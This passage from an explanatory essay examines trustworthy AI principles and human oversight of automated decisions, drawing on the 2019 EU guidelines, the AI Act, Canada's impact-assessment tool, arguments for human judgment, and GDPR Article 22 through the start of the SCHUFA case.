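# Trustworthy AI principles and human agency in shared decisions

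## What the trustworthy AI framework says

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. The definition comes from guidelines that a European expert group published in April 2019, and has since spread into legislation and academic research. The group's first requirement is human agency and oversight. Human agency is a person's ability to make their own informed choices, including whether and how to use an AI system. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor, correct, override or stop the system. Both matter most where people and machines share a decision, as when a judge reads a computed estimate of whether a defendant will return to court, or a university ranks applicants by a score before anyone reads their applications.

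The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Governments from Denmark to Singapore and several private initiatives were working on their own AI principles around that time. Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the group, argues in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission wanted another set because so many competing principles left organisations in the single European market unsure which to follow. The Commission also wanted something less abstract that people who build and use AI could apply. The group's 52 members published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments during a six-week consultation, and issued the final text on 8 April 2019.

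### From three components to a checklist

The framework is ordered from abstract to concrete, starting with three components. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws. Ethical AI also respects ethical principles and values, which may require more than the law does. Robust AI works dependably, both technically and socially, since a system can do harm even when everyone behind it means well.

The next layer holds four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results. The group drew these from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law. From the four principles it then derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises along these lines:

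- **Human agency and oversight:** systems should help people make informed decisions, support their fundamental rights and remain under human oversight.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** systems should be secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** organisations should protect personal data, look after its quality and control access to it.
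- **Transparency:** people should be able to trace how a system produced a result, get an explanation suited to them, and know when they are dealing with a machine.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those with a stake in the outcome.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** systems should benefit everyone, future generations included.
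- **Accountability:** somebody should answer for a system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people should have access to redress.

The framework's lowest level is a list of questions that an organisation can ask itself. The High-Level Expert Group on AI tested a first version with volunteers between June and December 2019 and published the final version as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). According to the list's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group reduced the number of questions, the duplication and the use of adjectives open to interpretation, and clearly separated legal obligations from recommendations. The group suggests that a mixed team complete the list, including, for example, designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. Its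 examples don't include the people whom the system will judge, although elsewhere in the document the group encourages organisations to involve all relevant stakeholders.

### The first requirement up close

Human agency and oversight has three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. Under ALTAI, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it turns to the list itself. The sample questions for this assessment include whether the system might discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age, and whether it respects the rights of the child, the protection of personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. For each right, the organisation should have a way to test for harm or remedy it.

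The part on human agency concerns two people whose interests can differ. One is the person who works with the system, such as a judge, a teacher or a loan officer, whom the group calls the end-user. The other is the person affected by the decision, whom the group calls the subject.

Several of the agency questions concern whether the system could lead end-users to rely on it too much or interfere with their decision-making in some other unintended way, and what procedures guard against this. The group expressly includes decision support, meaning systems that give a score, recommendation or draft to a person who takes the final decision. That settled a doubt about the 2018 draft, in which the group had defined AI as a system that acts in the physical or digital world. Loi (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response published by the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch,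 objected that a statistical model that only assists a human decision-maker does not act, so the draft might have left out the tools that raised concern.

The agency questions cover less for the affected person. They cover whether that person knows that an algorithm produced a decision or a piece of advice, whether they know they are talking to a machine, and whether the system could manipulate them or make them dependent on it. None of the agency questions covers the person's freedom to refuse the system or dispute its result; the guidelines place redress under accountability.

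Refusal is also difficult to arrange. The group's draft proposed an opt-out from some kinds of scoring. Loi asked whether a person who opted out would get a human judge who ignored all statistical knowledge, and who would bear the burden. Someone without a credit score may get no credit, and a student without grades may get no education. End-users can often stop using a tool, but the people it affects seldom have that choice, so they depend more on the framework's other protections.

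The oversight part begins with a choice of arrangement: a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and when to use it. The remaining questions are whether the people in charge of oversight have had specific training for it, whether the organisation can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether there is a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. These are sensible questions, but they establish only that the arrangements exist. None of them concerns how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine, so an organisation could answer yes to all of them even if its reviewer approved each result within seconds.

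### Why oversight needs the other six requirements

A hypothetical case in Ferrario's (2026) philosophical paper on AI law, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, shows how much a human overseer depends on the rest of the framework. A hospital emergency department uses an AI system to sort arriving patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then hits older patients hardest, and arriving patients no longer resemble those in the system's training data. The provider, the company that developed the system, retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and explanations such as "had this patient been ten years older, the priority would have been high". Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. Clinicians later notice that the explanations have become formulaic and uninformative,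 but the provider insists that it is still the same system.

Ferrario uses the case to ask when an updated system legally becomes a new one. But suppose a nurse in this department has full authority to overrule any score. Human oversight is then formally complete, but in practice the nurse also needs technical robustness, because without new tests nobody can tell whether last season's accuracy still holds during the outbreak. Data governance matters too, because two teams have altered the system separately, and unless they keep a shared record, nobody knows which patients' data shaped today's scores.

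Transparency helps both the nurse and the patient. An uninformative explanation gives the nurse no basis for disagreeing with a score, and a patient who does not know that a machine set the priority is unlikely to challenge it. Fairness is hard for the nurse to judge while seeing one patient at a time. If the system ranks older people too low, each score may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

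The principle of societal well-being applies to the system's goal. In Ferrario's example, the triage process aims to save as many years of life as possible. This is a contestable way to share out scarce care, and someone chose it long before the nurse's shift began. The provider has sold the system to twelve institutions, so the choice affects far more than one department. Accountability concerns what happens after a mistake. The provider can blame the hospital's engineers, and the hospital can blame the provider's updates. The nurse, who had the power to overrule the system, may end up blamed for a fault that neither the provider nor the hospital had disclosed.

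### The same demand in other international texts

Three other bodies have published voluntary texts that make similar demands with different emphases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The revised text includes human agency and oversight among the safeguards organisations should use to protect human rights and democratic values. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation puts more weight on responsibility. It states that a person or legal entity must always be answerable for what an AI system does, and that people should not, as a rule, hand over decisions about life and death. The 2023 framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the matter as risk management and has no separate principle of human agency. Organisations that adopt it define who oversees a system and document how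 that oversight works.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. Countries that join its Framework Convention on AI commit to respecting human dignity and individual autonomy, and to providing oversight suited to the context and its risks. The convention would bind them under international law once in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

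According to the Council of Europe, the treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification does not count towards the required three. The treaty would change little for companies in the EU, because the EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty to private firms through an existing law, the AI Act.

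### From guidelines to the AI Act

The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that openly builds on the 2019 guidelines. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, notes that under recital 7 the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act lists as needing strict safeguards. The Act's *Recital 27* goes through all seven requirements in the guidelines and calls them non-binding principles. It describes human agency and oversight as developing and using AI as "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and that people can properly control. The legislators want developers to build the principles into the design of AI models where possible, and they want voluntary codes of conduct to be based on them.

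Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties by themselves. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with the stated aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This aim is narrower than the expert group's, because respect for human autonomy was one of the group's four principles and Article 14 does not name it as a separate goal. A perfectly safe system that left its users with nothing to decide would therefore be a greater concern under the group's principles than under Article 14.

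The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations start in stages (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). In July 2026 the EU amended it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review (2026), the amendment moved the starting date for the listed high-risk uses, which include education and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European school or police force that buys a scoring system must obey data protection law and the parts of the AI Act that already apply, but the Act's rules on human oversight do not bind it.

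### Is "trustworthy" the right word?

Some critics doubt that "trustworthy" can describe a program, because people who trust someone feel betrayed when that person lets them down, and a program cannot betray anyone. Loi raised a version of this doubt against the draft, asking what the word adds to "reliable" or "ethical" and whether it is meant to describe the AI or the people behind it. Loi also noted that, on one common view, trusting someone means relying on them without checking what they do. Trust in this sense is hard to reconcile with a framework made up largely of checks, and especially with oversight, because an overseer who trusts a system this way is no longer checking what it does.

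The final guidelines give a partial answer. In Smuha's account, the three components apply to the actors and processes involved in an AI system, so the question of trustworthiness applies to the hospital and the software company as well as the software. Ferrario gives a fuller answer that builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, in which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. For Ferrario, an AI system deserves trust if it meets a set of commitments tied to its intended use, such as a level of accuracy or a safeguard against bias. Each commitment is documented, and the system is scored over time on how well it meets them all.

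This gives the word "trustworthy" a meaning that an auditor can test, and it drops the idea that trust excludes checking. However, it works because people make the commitments. In the triage case, the provider and the hospital made the promises, not the system. "Trustworthy AI" is then best read as shorthand for organisations that keep specific, documented promises about a system, which makes the objection to the word much weaker.

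*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics and found that research on trustworthiness focuses heavily on technical attributes at the expense of social and ethical ones. It describes trustworthiness as a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. Human agency is likely to be neglected under these conditions, because a provider can measure accuracy and put it in a contract far more easily than it can measure whether a nurse feels free to disagree with an AI system's score.

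### Voluntary principles and their conflicts

A more practical complaint is that organisations face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. When ALTAI appeared, Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that it was not mandatory and that no certification scheme yet existed for companies to show they followed the list. Companies could also leave out any parts they chose. The High-Level Expert Group on AI did not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI would meet the seven requirements. Critics had reason to suspect that industry preferred guidelines without penalties, because by Loi's count business representatives held 24 of the group's 52 seats and civil society held five.

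Smuha replies that the group saw the danger and wrote requirements and a checklist so that signing up to the guidelines would not become an "empty PR-exercise". Legislators gave a better answer in 2024, when the AI Act made parts of the voluntary 2019 text binding. Few other sets of AI principles have become law even in part. This answer is still only partial, because the oversight duty covers only high-risk systems and will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Everything outside the Act's binding articles remains optional.

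The other half of the complaint is that the principles conflict, which making them legally binding would not resolve. Loi gives several examples. A complete record of the data behind every decision helps auditors but may expose private information about the people in it. Openness about how a system works helps the people it is used to judge, but it also helps anyone who wants to game the system and may reveal trade secrets. Different standards of fairness can also conflict. Suppose that men released on parole commit violent crimes more often than women do. A parole board could aim to release men and women at the same rate, or to give the same chance of release to men and women who would not reoffend. Loi points to mathematical proofs that imposing equal distributions of this kind means giving up predictions that are equally likely to be correct for both groups. The draft contained no procedure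 for resolving such conflicts.

Loi concedes that a fixed rule for such conflicts would have been more controversial than a list of principles to weigh case by case, and asks only for some indication of how to weigh them. The group responded in the final guidelines by placing trade-offs under accountability. It expects organisations to identify trade-offs, and to justify and document their choices. This usefully makes the choice visible, but leaves it with the organisation that runs the system. A hospital that finds careful human review too slow for a crowded emergency department could cut back that review, document its reasons, and still be following the guidelines.

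## Choosing which decisions to delegate

An organisation decides how much human review to keep as part of deciding what to delegate, before it considers how well the reviewers do their job. For each task, it asks how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it, then divides the work between people and machines accordingly.

A hypothetical European university receives 10,000 applications for 2,000 places. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take 2,500 hours, or more than six full weeks for a team of ten admissions officers. The university therefore buys a system that checks that forms are complete, scores each applicant out of 100 based on grades, an essay and references, ranks the applicants by score, and rejects the bottom half. The officers read the other 5,000 applications and choose whom to admit. Although an applicant sees a single decision, the university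 can decide separately whether to delegate each of these four tasks.

### Three ways to keep people involved

The European expert group's 2019 guidelines describe three arrangements. With a **human-in-the-loop**, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, so an admissions officer could open any file and change the score before the result goes out. With a **human-on-the-loop**, a person can intervene during design and monitors the system as it runs. Officers would help choose what the score measures and then watch the overall results for problems, without looking at every applicant. With a **human-in-command**, people oversee the system's whole activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The university's leaders might use the score for engineering but not for music, or drop it altogether.

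Human-in-command is compatible with both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, and probably necessary for them, because somebody has to decide whether the system should run at all. Writers on autonomous weapons often use "human-on-the-loop" for a supervisor who can stop an action already under way, whereas the expert group's definition mentions only intervention in the design and monitoring afterwards. A university that buys a system with "human-on-the-loop oversight" should ask which kind it is getting.

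The group conceded that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A bank's fraud filter has to act faster than anyone can read, and an officer who spends the morning checking for missing signatures has less time to read essays. To compensate, the group added a rule that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

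The group didn't specify how much testing makes up for a given loss of oversight. Suppose nobody reads the 5,000 rejected applications, but officers re-read a random 300 of them and find no mistakes. Using a common rule of thumb, which divides three by the sample size, they could be about 95% confident that the system wrongly rejected no more than 1% of the 5,000 applicants. That could still be 50 people, and the officers wouldn't know who they were. Such monitoring works well for mistakes that an office can tolerate at a known rate, but it does much less for an individual with a strong claim to a correct result.

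### Deciding to delegate, and deciding again

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls argue in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) that respecting autonomy means letting people keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. People may delegate the rest when there is a strong enough reason, such as better results. They should also be able to take a delegated decision back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane.

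The example works because airlines keep pilots who can still fly. An admissions office that has let its application readers go can't take scoring back in the middle of the season, even if its contract with the provider allows it. Keeping the power to decide again therefore means paying staff who can still do the work, an expense an organisation may be tempted to cut once the machine seems to work.

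The principle also doesn't specify which people decide. The university's managers choose to delegate the scoring without consulting the applicants, who are affected by the results.

Taking back a delegation doesn't undo what the machine has already done. If the university switches the system off in May, that won't help an applicant who was rejected in March and whose place has gone to someone else. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation covers this problem better. Its member states accepted that people may cede control to a machine in limited contexts because it is more effective, but they called for a human to make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. They also ruled out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

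A university rejection is a borderline case for delegation. The admissions office can correct a mistake with an email while places remain, but the applicant may lose a year if the mistake is found after they are filled. The same task can therefore need more human involvement late in the admissions season than at the start.

### How the AI Act sorts uses

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into categories in advance, because legislators can't assess every task individually. It bans some uses even when people supervise them carefully. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. The university couldn't use software to read applicants' emotions from their faces during interviews, even if an officer made the final decision.

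High-risk uses rank below the banned ones. They are legal but will carry strict duties from December 2027. The Act lists them under eight areas, and they include deciding who gains admission to a university. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the main guide to which uses count as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so details may still change.

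Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. This matters for general-purpose chatbots, whose providers tend to advertise them for almost anything. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* calls the result a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules. A deployer could also take on the provider's legal duties, for example if the university used a chatbot to rank applicants when its provider had not intended it for high-risk uses.

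Article 6(3) of the Act then lets some systems out of the high-risk class, even though they serve a listed purpose. A provider can claim an exemption if its system does one of four things:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting applications by level of study or spotting duplicates.
- **Improving the result of finished human work**, such as polishing the wording of a text without changing its conclusions.
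- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as admissions decisions that depart from earlier practice, provided that the system doesn't replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task**, such as indexing or translating the documents that an officer will later assess.

The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks applicants makes a value judgement about them, so its task is not merely procedural. Any system that profiles people is also excluded, where profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their likely performance. The university's scoring tool would almost certainly be ineligible for both reasons.

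A provider can claim an exemption without prior approval. It assesses its own system, documents the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Regulators can check the classification later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Until they do, none of the high-risk duties, including human oversight, apply to an exempt system, so the process relies heavily on the provider's honesty.

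The Act also covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which requires that they infer how to produce their outputs. A simple formula that rejects every applicant whose average grade is below a fixed cutoff may therefore fall outside the Act, even though its rejections could be more fully automated than those from a high-risk system.

### Why adding a reviewer doesn't change the category

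In the draft, the European Commission says that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by having a person approve each score, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

If adding a reviewer removed the high-risk status, it would also remove the legal requirements that the reviewer be competent and have real authority. A provider could then avoid the oversight rules by adding a token reviewer.

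Human involvement still counts, but only as evidence of what the system's task is. If officers assess every application in full and the software only translates foreign certificates, the officers' work helps to show that the translation is preparatory. The Commission distinguishes general information, such as a reference to the relevant admission rules, from a specific recommendation about a case. A system that produces recommendations influences the outcome too much to count as preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision. Most decision support for individual cases would therefore stay in the high-risk class.

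Providers can fairly complain that a system gets the same classification whether a university's officers read every file and treat the score as a second opinion or approve scores in bulk. But they have to classify the system before it goes on the market, when they can't know how each customer will use it. A rule based on purpose is cruder than one based on actual practice, but it is much harder to evade.

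The Commission closes a related loophole by treating connected systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Software that only extracts grades from transcripts might be exempt on its own, but it loses the exemption if it passes those grades to the scoring tool. This makes sense because a transcript reader that mistakes an 8 for a 3 can ruin an applicant's chances before scoring begins.

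### Canada's scoring method

Canada's federal government uses a formula to decide how much human involvement a system needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions or related assessments about people and businesses. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. As in the EU, adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the rules.

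The method works like a short algorithm. In the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it runs as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77.
2. The risk points give a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.
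3. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.
4. The level determines what the department must do, including how far people must take part in decisions.

| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required | No special approval |
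| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | None required | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still increases with the level, but the table's last two columns follow the wording from before the amendments, so the exact requirements may have changed.

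At Level III, the directive is stricter than the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system but doesn't generally require a person to make each decision.

The formula's great advantage is that it gives a definite answer, which departments must publish, but some of its results are odd. A system with a raw score of 95 out of 169, or 56%, belongs in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has also earned 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II, where it can decide without human involvement. The same happens to any raw score from about 87 to 99. This is reasonable if the department earned its points through better data or a good appeals process. It is harder to defend if many of the points came from consultations and privacy protections, which do little for someone the system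 wrongly turns down.

Adding up points also makes the stakes count for less. The questions about the type of decision and its impact are worth 60 points together, and a system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would get 36%, which is only Level II. Real systems will nearly always score some points for their data and algorithms, but a very serious decision made with simple software could still rank lower than its effects deserve. The instructions also tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes the system look safer.

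### Dividing up the admissions work

Neither the Act nor the Canadian formula gives the university a complete plan, but together with the 2019 arrangements they suggest one.

Checking forms suits human-on-the-loop oversight because mistakes do little harm and the office can fix them within days. The Commission's draft suggests that software for flagging incomplete forms could be exempt, but its example is a system that sends the form back to the applicant to complete. If the university's system rejected incomplete forms outright, an applicant could lose a place because of an unreadable scan, so the check would need the same safeguards as any other rejection.

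Scoring is high-risk under the Act, but its most serious faults, such as a bias against older patients in the triage example, may not show in any single score. Human-on-the-loop oversight with heavy testing is therefore the better starting point. Officers should help choose the criteria, run the tool on last year's applications before it goes live, and compare results across groups during the season. They also need the power to correct an individual score when they find an error.

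Ranking applicants calls for a human in the loop, at least near the cut-off. A small scoring error makes no difference to the applicant in 50th place, whose application officers will read anyway, but it could push someone from 4,990th to 5,010th, below the cut-off. Officers could read the 500 applications just below the cut-off in about 125 hours and move applicants up where the scoring missed something.

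The university's leaders stay in charge throughout. They decide whether the savings justify using the system, and they have to keep enough trained readers to manage without it.

The university should delegate rejections least, because they have the most serious consequences, which become hard to reverse once the places are full. The system can propose rejections, but a person should make them. Reading all 5,000 of these applications in full would take 1,250 hours and use up the time that the system saved. Spending five minutes on each would take about 417 hours, or roughly one working week for the team of ten. That is feasible, provided that an officer can make a real decision in five minutes with the file and a low score on the screen.

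## Why a person should decide, and what counts as deciding

Having officers make every rejection themselves takes the university about 417 hours, while software could do the work in seconds. The usual justification, that people catch mistakes a machine misses, would no longer hold if the machine became more accurate than the officers. The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find the argument plausible today but expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves". The case for human decisions would then have to rest, instead of on accuracy, on the applicant's dignity, the need for someone to be responsible, the importance of giving reasons, or the value of being judged by someone who could be in the applicant's place.

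### Dignity, responsibility and reasons

The dignity argument starts from the complaint that a score treats an applicant as a member of a group. The software finds a pattern in how past students with similar records did and applies it to someone new. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) notes that every rule has exceptions and proposes three factors for judging whether a data-driven rule respects a person's right to be an exception: individualization, uncertainty and harm. An applicant whose grades collapsed while a parent was ill might be an exception, and an officer who read the essay could notice.

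But an officer who applies a fixed grade cut-off also treats the applicant as a member of a group. Software could partly respect the right, for instance by passing every uncertain case to a person. This version of the argument supports careful attention to unusual applicants, but not a human decision for all 10,000.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) go further, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. If the score predicts university grades, a university that follows it is selecting for predicted grades, even if it tells applicants that it values character or promise. Claims that a machine is "more accurate" therefore deserve suspicion, because accuracy is always accuracy at predicting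 some target, and people have to choose the target. Solove and Matsumi's argument supports having people set the criteria and read whatever can't be quantified. It doesn't show that a person will add much by checking a finished score, and they warn that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

Responsibility calls for an accountable institution, but it is a weaker reason for having a person decide than one might expect. A wronged applicant needs somebody who has to answer the complaint and can put things right. The university can do this even if no officer made the decision. It can reopen a place, pay compensation or stop using the system, and a court can order it to. An officer adds something only if they have enough control to refuse a bad rejection. Otherwise, like the triage nurse, they may take the blame for other people's faults. Green (2021), in *The flaws of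 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can give agencies a false sense of security and help them avoid accountability.

The argument from reasons is mostly an argument for an appeal. An applicant wants to know why the university said no, and to reply to someone who might reconsider. The university could explain a machine's decision afterwards and let a person with real authority hear the reply. A later section covers these rights to explanation and appeal. Someone has to hear the applicant before the places are full, because a rejection is hard to reverse after that.

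### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be exposed, in turn, to decisions of the same kind. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the jury trial. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be a defendant in another trial. They argue that this possibility gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of God" and makes the verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. They don't claim that people invented juries for this reason.

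On this view, a machine's accuracy is irrelevant. Even a perfect robot judge could never stand trial, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only once the legal system has robot defendants. In a follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

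This is the only one of the four arguments that directly requires a person to make the decision. Letting people appeal to a human judge wouldn't satisfy it, because the machine's verdict would stand for everyone who didn't appeal.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If its purpose is to restrain judges who might otherwise be careless or cruel, a machine that was reliably neither would not need the restraint. The reply's success depends largely on whether judgment by an equal matters in itself or because of how equals tend to behave. Anyone who thinks self-government is valuable in itself can resist the reply, at least for criminal punishment, where the state uses force against a citizen in the name of the other citizens.

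The argument is much weaker in an admissions office. Officers were once applicants, but they won't compete for a place at the university where they work. Mercy also has different effects when places are limited. A judge can shorten one prison sentence without lengthening another, but an officer who admits someone out of sympathy takes the place from another applicant, who may have had an equally hard year and not written about it.

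### A right to a good machine instead

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there is any general right to a human decision. Huq considers four possible grounds for one: accuracy across the population, each person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that official decisions are poorly reasoned or not individualized enough, and harmful effects on other people. Huq finds that none justifies a general right.

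Defenders of human judgment often don't compare machine errors with human ones, which can also be hard to correct. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a summary of Huq's article, explains that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless there is some reason to think machine errors are harder to remedy. A right to a human decision could also block improvements, since developers can keep working on a machine's faults. Huq concedes that algorithms may do worse than people at some decisions, but would generally rather improve the machines than replace them with humans.

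Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If it gives each applicant in a group a 70% chance of finishing a degree, about 70% of them should finish. Such a right would help with the bias against older patients that the triage nurse couldn't see.

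But calibration alone would be a weak protection. If 80% of a university's students finish their degrees, a tool that gave every one of them an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. The right would have to cover how well the tool distinguishes students who would finish from those who wouldn't, and whether it is calibrated for each group. Admissions offices also lack evidence about the people with the most reason to complain, because rejected applicants never enrol and the university can't observe whether they would have finished.

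An essay in the online magazine *Psyche*, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, extends the case against individual remedies. Suppose that the students who contest their low grades mostly have wealthy parents, and that the grades were correct. Human reviewers might raise them anyway, increasing the total number of errors. The essay therefore recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases. The concern is fair when appeals depend on who complains, and a university could reduce the problem by reviewing every application near the cut-off. But an applicant whose transcript the software misread still needs a person who can correct the error.

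Outside the criminal courts, the case for an accountable institution, tested tools and a person who can be reached in time is clearer than the case for having a human make every decision. But European law has restricted fully automated decisions for decades, so organisations need to know when a decision counts as human.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction on solely automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU broadened the rule in 1995 and later included it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

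Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

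Adding a reviewer leaves a system in the AI Act's high-risk class, but it can take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR altogether. A university that wants to avoid Article 22's restrictions therefore has an incentive to have a nominal reviewer click "approve" 5,000 times.

A recent fine strengthens that incentive. In August 2026 the French regulator, CNIL, announced that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers couldn't earn through the platform while blocked. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents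 between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

According to the regulator, nobody was involved at all, so the case does not settle how much a person must do. European data protection authorities had partly answered that question in guidance from 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the British regulator, the ICO, summarised their common position as requiring that reviewers not routinely apply the system's recommendation and that they have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Reviewers should also weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account.

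### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay their debts and sells it to banks, which decide whether to lend.

A bank refused someone credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the applicant asked for information about the logic behind the score and for data to be deleted. The dispute reached the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The answer seemed to be no, because SCHUFA only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

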